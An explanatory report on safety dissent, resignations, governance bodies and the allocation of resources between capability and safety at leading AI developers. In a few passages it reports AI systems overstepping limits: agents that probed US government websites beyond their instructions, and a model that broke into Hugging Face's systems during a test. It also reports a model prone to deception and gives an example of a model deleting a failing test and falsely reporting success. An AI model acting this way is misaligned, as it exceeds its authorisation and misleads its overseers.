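# Internal dissent, risk disclosure and the balance between capability and safety research at leading AI developers

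## The companies, their safety teams and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The five most often named are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Many people who work at these companies, including some who run them, think that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes having faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that companies do not yet have adequate safeguards for the most capable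 systems. Disputes inside these firms are unusual because staff and managers often agree that the danger is real but disagree about whether a particular model, test result or deadline is acceptable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the first. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need a little under four months to reach that threshold. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

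The act also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition sets a legal minimum for what counts as catastrophic, though many people inside the companies worry about much greater harm.

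### Capability, safety and alignment

Capability research aims to make models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. An example is developing a training method that lets a model keep working on a programming job for a day, when earlier models lost track of the task after an hour. Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the harm models could do, through misuse or their own behaviour. A safety team might measure how much a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, then build a filter to block such answers.

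Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. For example, if a programmer asks a model to fix a program that fails a test, an aligned model repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the test and report success. Alignment research is one part of safety research. The virus filter belongs to a different part because it guards against the user, and it would be needed even if the model itself behaved perfectly.

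In practice, safety and capability research overlap. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, as the OpenAI Foundation notes, did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models better behaved, but also much more useful and hence easier to sell. A gain in capability can also create a safety problem. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. Anyone measuring a company's safety effort has to decide how to classify work like this.

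### From pretraining to release

A model starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts the data well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An objection at this stage rests on a forecast that the company's security or alignment methods will not be good enough for a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic acted on a concern of this kind in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

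Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. A model rewarded for finishing a task may learn to finish it by means its developers would have forbidden. By this stage, objectors can cite the behaviour of the model in training or of its predecessors. In late September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

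Developers test intermediate versions of a model during training, so testing and training overlap. Much of the testing follows the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level required stronger safeguards but did not forbid release. Someone objecting at the testing stage can therefore argue that the test missed something, that the safeguards are too weak, or that the model is unacceptable for a reason the thresholds do not cover.

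GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been a case of the last sort. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, which makes it one of the clearer public examples of staff objections affecting a release. Accounts of the outcome differ. Beaumont calls it a delay, Jackson says a planned October release was scrapped, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes a choice not to release the model.

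Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. It can begin well before release and continue indefinitely even if the model is never released. Objecting at this stage is awkward because the colleagues who would lose access are the ones who find the model useful. The law also regulates internal deployment more lightly. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until release, even if it already uses the model internally. Large developers must still explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

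Release is the last point when an objection can keep a model from the public entirely. Stopping a model is also most expensive then, because the company has already paid for the training and may have customers waiting. After release, a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published for download.

### Chips, people, time and attention

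Capability and safety teams compete for the same resources, most obviously computing power. The chips that train the next model could also run safety experiments on the current one or serve paying customers. Companies cannot quickly end the shortage by spending more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its share sale as showing about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing, and expects the company to need more.

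Skilled people are also scarce, and many of them could work on either capability or alignment, so each researcher who moves to alignment leaves one fewer on capability. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, took Amodei's essay to mean that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers to alignment, and he considered this a real sacrifice on top of the six weeks.

Calendar time before a release is harder to divide, because a week of extra testing delays everybody. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could use up a good part of a company's lead.

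Leadership's attention is the least visible of the four. Somebody senior has to read the test results, understand the objection and accept the drawbacks of acting on it, alongside their other duties. The day after OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman was due to give the keynote at the company's developer conference and its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting.

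### Who can delay or stop a model

Normally the chief executive and senior managers make decisions, and the board of directors can overrule or replace them. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interest. Each has also added another body to this structure.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company and can remove them. It kept this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, under a condition set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring, but that figure describes ownership of shares.

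The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It has had authority to delay releases since 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that the committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and that directors may consider only the mission, not financial interests, on such matters. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor.

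These powers are strong on paper, but in October 2025 the Foundation's board and the company's board consisted of the same people apart from Kolter, as the former employee Page Hedley pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. This made the Foundation's board a weak check on the company, because its directors would have had to dismiss themselves. Christiano has since joined the Foundation's board and the committee, with only a non-voting observer's seat at the company.

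The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board, while the founders keep just over half the votes on other shareholder matters. When Anthropic first explained the Trust, it had five members and could choose only part of the board. Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board, according to Anthropic. The Trust influences any one model only indirectly, through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not really an AI safety body.

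Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose management and board have the final say over it, as over any other division, with no comparable foundation or trust above it. Mark Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta, and Elon Musk at xAI. Special shares that keep founders in charge are common in the industry, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, treats Anthropic's as another example.

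All of these bodies are part of the companies or were set up by them. Jackson credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but still objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Handing the decision to someone else is difficult because most of the people best placed to judge a model currently work for the company that made it.

### What staff know, and what it costs to say it

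Employees can see how an unreleased model behaves, which tests the company ran or cut short, what went wrong internally, and which team got the chips. No single employee sees all of this, and an engineer on one project may badly misjudge the whole. Outsiders have much less information. They have the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks, and in some cases a risk report, in which the developer argues how much danger all its models pose together. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and has outside parties review them. The company chooses most of what goes into both kinds of document.

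SB 53 narrows this gap more for the state government than for the public. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model got around its safeguards could help attackers. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company withheld something for a good reason or because it was convenient.

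The government-website incidents illustrate the gap. They happened in the summer, but the public did not hear of them until late September. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said then that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but Condon noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Staff with access to the logs could presumably have found out whether it was true.

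Employees who want to close that gap themselves have reasons to hesitate. Most private employment in the United States is "at will", which means the employer can end it at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful. A researcher who is dismissed also loses access to the models and the evidence, and therefore much of the ability to keep making the case.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees typically earn over several years, so those who leave early give some up. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its employees can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. According to Gioino, the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft holds 27%, which leaves 47% for employees and other investors. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. If an employee publicly warns that a model is dangerous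 and people believe it, the warning could lower the value of that employee's savings and those of their colleagues.

It is hard to tell how much these incentives discourage employees from speaking out. The same shares have made some employees rich enough to leave, and people with rare skills can find other work. An employee may also say nothing because they think the company is handling things well. But because of the incentives, employees' silence is weak evidence that all is well at a developer, and a warning from someone with a lot to lose deserves a hearing, though it can be wrong.

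The questions here are who inside a developer may object and whether objecting changes anything; who is told about the risks, and how much; and how the companies divide chips, people and time between making their models more capable and making them safe.

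## Resigning over safety

Since 2024, several researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly explained why. A resignation in protest is a voluntary departure by someone who leaves largely because they object to what the company is doing, and who says so. Many of the departures that newspapers group under "safety" do not meet this definition.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment. He said that a lack of support for alignment work at OpenAI was not why he left. He left Anthropic six months later. Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wishing him well. This was ordinary turnover, even though Schulman was senior and the two employers were rivals.

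Dismissal differs from resignation because the employee doesn't choose it. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner says that a memo he sent the board about poor security was part of the reason, which OpenAI denies. He may have been right about the security, but an outsider can't tell from the firing what he would have sacrificed to make the point.

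*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts the departures of Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever as motivated by safety, but both fit that description only loosely. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, but added that Google had acted responsibly. He objected to where the technology was heading. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after disputes over safety and a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. He may well have left in protest, but he didn't say so, and his farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI.

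### Founders who leave

Dario Amodei's departure is harder to classify. He co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. In a friendly announcement, OpenAI said the group's new project would probably involve more research and less product development.

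According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he wanted to build a more trusted model. He later cited distrust and dishonesty in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, which *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises.

If that account is right, Amodei objected from the start, but his objection led to the creation of a competitor. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share listing could value it at close to $2 trillion. A founder who says he couldn't trust his old employer is also giving customers and recruits a reason to prefer his new firm. His departure is therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI than it would have been if he had left the industry. It also added another company to the race that later resigners complain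 about.

The xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within about a day of each other in February 2026. Both spoke warmly of the company and looked forward to what came next. Ba predicted that AI systems would probably start improving themselves within a year, a prospect that has led others to resign, but he raised no objection to it. Musk then said that a reorganisation had meant parting with some people, so some of that month's exits from xAI may not have been voluntary. On the public record, neither Wu nor Ba left in protest, although press accounts often listed their departures beside two that were closer to protests.

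### Five departures, 2024 to early 2026

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and he and Greg Brockman followed with a longer defence of the company's record. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

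Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He made two allegations that others could check. He said OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract forbidding them to criticise it, and put their shares at risk if they refused. He also said Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI told The New York Times that it was proud of its safety record, and Microsoft denied the claim about India.

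Steven Adler, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left the company after four years. He wrote that the pace of development terrified him, that the race to AGI was a very risky gamble, and that no lab had solved alignment. He argued that even a developer that wants to be careful comes under pressure when others can cut corners to catch up. Adler did not accuse OpenAI of any particular act, so the company had little to rebut.

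In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work there and said the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI. His closest remark to an accusation, quoted in NE Herald's *World in peril*, was that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say what the pressures were or what anyone had set aside. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's research but that he had not been its head of safety.

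Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week because the company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her complaint was about the business model rather than extinction or runaway AI. In a New York Times essay quoted by BBC News, she wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and argued that advertising built on those disclosures could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI had already published rules promising that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Hitzig worried that the revenue would lead the company to weaken these rules over time.

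### What Jacob Coxon alleged

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he had moved there partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. He now intended to leave the industry altogether.

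Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Self-improving superintelligence would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

He then criticized each company for something different. At OpenAI, he wrote, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". (Nolan's report omits "many", which makes the claim apply to all of the staff rather than part of it.) At Anthropic, he wrote, the stakes were "well-understood" but the company was "locked in a race to get there first". He wrote that its people believe nobody else will act responsibly and conclude that they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. Amodei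 and his colleagues founded the company on a similar argument.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon's thread described the safety work at both companies as inadequate to the pressure on it, but not as fake. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He added that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people inside Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

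A reporter at Fortune (2026) objected that warnings like this leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did, however, offer suggestions for governments and companies. He thought agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development had become more viable since July, when OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that preventing a global race might still take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

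Anthropic disputed little of this. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", had always been open about the risks, and wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* notes how much that position overlaps with Coxon's. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

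Amodei went further than his company's spokesperson. Four days after the thread, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted his view that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) argued that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because the two men shared a diagnosis but Coxon had floated a ban while Amodei ruled out halting training. That criticism was fair in September, but in November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks. Nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation caused the delay.

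### Which allegations held up

Kokotajlo's claims have held up best. Within weeks of his departure, Vox published OpenAI's exit documents, which contained the terms he had described, and OpenAI dropped those terms. After first issuing a denial, Microsoft told The New York Times that it had run a small test in India with an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand.

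Leike's complaint about computing power has partial support. OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and several people familiar with the matter told Fortune in 2024 that the team never received it. Their accounts support his, but they are also testimony. His larger claim, that OpenAI had pushed safety aside in favour of products, is a judgement about priorities that a reader could dispute even after seeing all the figures.

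Hitzig's factual premise was not in doubt, because OpenAI itself had announced the advertising. She also suspected, but did not claim as fact, that the company was already eroding its principles to keep people using ChatGPT for longer.

Coxon's most startling claim was that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This no longer rests on his word alone, since two current Anthropic researchers publicly backed much of his account. What he wrote about pace also has support. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day he resigned that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Coxon is the main source for other parts of the thread. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces his statement that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately",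 but he named none of them. No one has established how many people at OpenAI fail to take the stakes seriously.

Sharma didn't tie his remark about pressure to any decision, so it can't be confirmed or refuted. NE Herald describes online speculation that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards to release products faster, but Sharma never alleged this.

### From a resignation to a danger

People who cite a resignation as evidence of danger usually have an argument like this in mind:

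1. The person who left knew things that outsiders don't.
2. Leaving cost that person money, position or both.
3. People rarely pay such a price for a claim they don't believe.
4. What an informed person sincerely believes is probably true.

These premises would imply that the danger is probably real. The argument gives fairly good grounds for believing that people who resign over safety are sincere, but much weaker grounds for inferring from their sincerity that they are right.

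The financial cost of resigning also varies. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract although he thought this would lose him shares worth, by his account, about 85% of his family's wealth. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still holds OpenAI shares, which would presumably lose value in a scare about both companies. That counts against the theory that talk of catastrophe is a way of making the products seem all-powerful, which Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, attributes to sceptics. Leike went to a competitor whose value has since risen enormously, so his departure may have cost him nothing.

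People who resign over safety can have other motives and still be sincere. Sharma wrote that he hoped to study poetry. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo attributes the timing to an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. The timing shows that Coxon wanted attention for his warning, as most people who issue warnings do.

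How much weight a sincere belief deserves depends on what the person was in a position to know. A pretraining researcher can see very well how fast models are improving, but may know little about the company's alignment plans and less about whether governments will step in. Coxon's central claim is a forecast about several companies over several years, and four months inside Anthropic give him only a modest advantage over a well-read outsider. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. The engineer was presumably sincere and had inside knowledge, but was wrong about the date.

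Outsiders also learn less from a resignation when the belief behind it is unsurprising. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Anyone who knew of that survey already knew that many experts were worried, and learns little more from one worried expert leaving a job. Such percentages are not measurements, and The Next Web notes that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at practically zero.

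Public resignations also give a biased sample of employees' views, because the public seldom hears from those who saw the same evidence and stayed, whether they were satisfied or afraid to speak. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees handles safety well, and each employee still has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of publicly resigning in alarm. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is about 86%. At a reckless company of the same size, where each employee's chance is five times higher, it is over 99.9%. One resignation is therefore almost no help in telling the two companies apart. Ten in a year would be a few thousand times more likely at the reckless company if employees decided independently. But they know one another and read the same essays, so the true ratio would be much lower.

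Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's, but the size of the audience is not evidence that a warning is true. Paddo attributes the post's reach to the colleagues who backed Coxon in public. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing, since a backlash against data centres had made voters receptive, and on what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, whereas confirmation from colleagues with inside knowledge is evidence for a claim.

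A resignation over safety is therefore a good reason to investigate a specific allegation, though it is a poor substitute for investigating. Kokotajlo's departure was informative mainly because he identified what to investigate.

### Staying or leaving

A resignation may inform the public, but it ends the employee's influence inside the company. Chat GPT Is Eating the World argues that Coxon might have done more good by raising his concerns from within, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, shares much of Coxon's alarm but has stayed. In a thread that The Code archived, he explains that he does safety research there because he hopes to make outcomes as bad as extinction less likely.

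One argument for staying is access, since the most capable models and the chips to study them are inside a few companies. Another is that if worried people leave, less worried people will take their jobs and sit in the meetings where managers decide what to release. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed although he thinks the company has no plan clearly on track to align superintelligence. He does believe it is trying its best.

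Coxon replies that this reasoning never gives anyone grounds to stop. Every researcher and every company can say that the work will happen anyway, and it happens partly because they all say so. He asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Their skills are scarce, so threatening to withdraw them gives them some leverage. Cautious staff may also make a company look safer than it is, and those who own shares in it have a reason to overrate the good they do by staying.

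Whether resigning is the right choice depends largely on the job. A pretraining researcher who stays makes models more capable, even if they raise concerns in meetings. If they leave and someone equally good replaces them, development hardly slows, so most of the effect of leaving comes from what they say publicly when they go. When a safety researcher leaves, the developer loses work that people worried about risk want done, so the resignation needs a much larger public effect to make up for the loss. By this reasoning, Coxon and Marks could both have chosen correctly. Leike avoided the dilemma by continuing his alignment research at a rival developer, but that option is open only to people who trust the rival more.

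The size of the public effect is hard to judge. After Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development, though paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting it. Kokotajlo has probably had more influence as an outside forecaster than he had at OpenAI. Attention to Sharma's letter faded within weeks. The value of staying varies just as widely, because it depends on whether managers listen. The OpenAI researchers whose concerns apparently held back GPT-6.1 Astra could not have done that after resigning.

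## Dissent by people who stay

Most employees who disagree with an AI developer about safety keep their jobs. They can argue inside the company, disagree publicly under their own names, sign a statement with many colleagues, or talk to reporters who agree not to name them.

For employees who stay, arguing inside the company is usually the least risky form of dissent. A researcher who objects to a launch in a meeting may annoy a manager or lose a promotion, but breaks no rule. Outsiders tend to hear about such arguments only when somebody leaves, testifies or leaks a document, and then they hear one side. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI researchers and other staff say they helped turn the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing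 bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy follows from what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash. All these explanations fit the same decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much the researchers' arguments mattered.

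Disagreeing in public under one's own name is riskier, but much easier for others to check, because readers know who is speaking, what job they do and exactly what they said, and colleagues can correct them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the firings may have made other staff more careful about what they post.

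A collective statement spreads the risk, because a company can't easily fire a thousand people. Anyone can count the signatures and look up the names. But the signatories have to agree on a text, and one that a thousand people can accept will probably be milder than what many of them think.

An employee who talks anonymously to a reporter faces no consequences unless the company identifies them, in which case they may lose their job. Readers can't check who the source is and usually can't check the claim, so they have to trust the reporter's judgement of what the source was in a position to know.

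### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Directors can dissent too, and they can dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example.

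Sutskever explained his part in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board without a majority friendly to Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved.

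Safety was only part of the reason for the firing, though people often remember it as the whole reason. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes one such dispute, in which Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go before the safety board that the company shared with Microsoft, but the top lawyer did not back this up. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the removal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. These accounts can all be true. The directors had decided that they couldn't supervise a chief executive whose reports they didn't believe, and safety was one of the things they were supposed to supervise.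 They don't seem to have been objecting to a particular dangerous model.

Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of the employees. Sutskever signed the letter too and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

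The board hadn't told the 700 people who signed the letter what it accused Altman of, so the letter is poor evidence that they had looked into his honesty and found nothing wrong. They also had money at stake. A sale of employees' shares was pending at a valuation of about $86 billion, and it would probably have collapsed along with the company.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and used it, but OpenAI was worth little without its researchers or Microsoft's money and computers, and both the researchers and Microsoft were ready to follow him. Employees acting together had more power than the directors, and they used it to overrule the only people at OpenAI with formal authority over its chief executive.

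Staff still have much of this leverage. Curi describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and suggests that any deal a company makes with the government or its rivals now has to satisfy these researchers. But the 2023 letter succeeded quickly because the staff, Microsoft and other investors all wanted the same thing. Investors would probably oppose staff who demanded slower development, and a rival seems unlikely to hire them all to work more slowly. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model, since training one can cost billions of dollars and the leaders control the budget.

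### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, it argues, capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them, and society may need a way to gain time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

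The statement does not describe those tools. They would presumably include a way for one country to verify that another isn't secretly carrying out a training run that both have agreed to put off.

On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed the statement asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). The statement's page later listed 1,171 names, Nolan counted more than 1,300 in early September, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* put the number at roughly 1,400 a few days after that. Most signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which together employ far more people. The most senior included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

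A statement with those signatories probably doesn't count as dissent, meaning disagreement with a company's decisions, because it criticises no company's decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, so a junior researcher at either firm took almost no risk by signing, and Amodei can hardly dissent from the company he runs. Signing may have taken slightly more courage at Meta, which declined to comment, and at Google, which did not immediately respond to CNN's questions (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), although a very senior colleague had also signed at each company.

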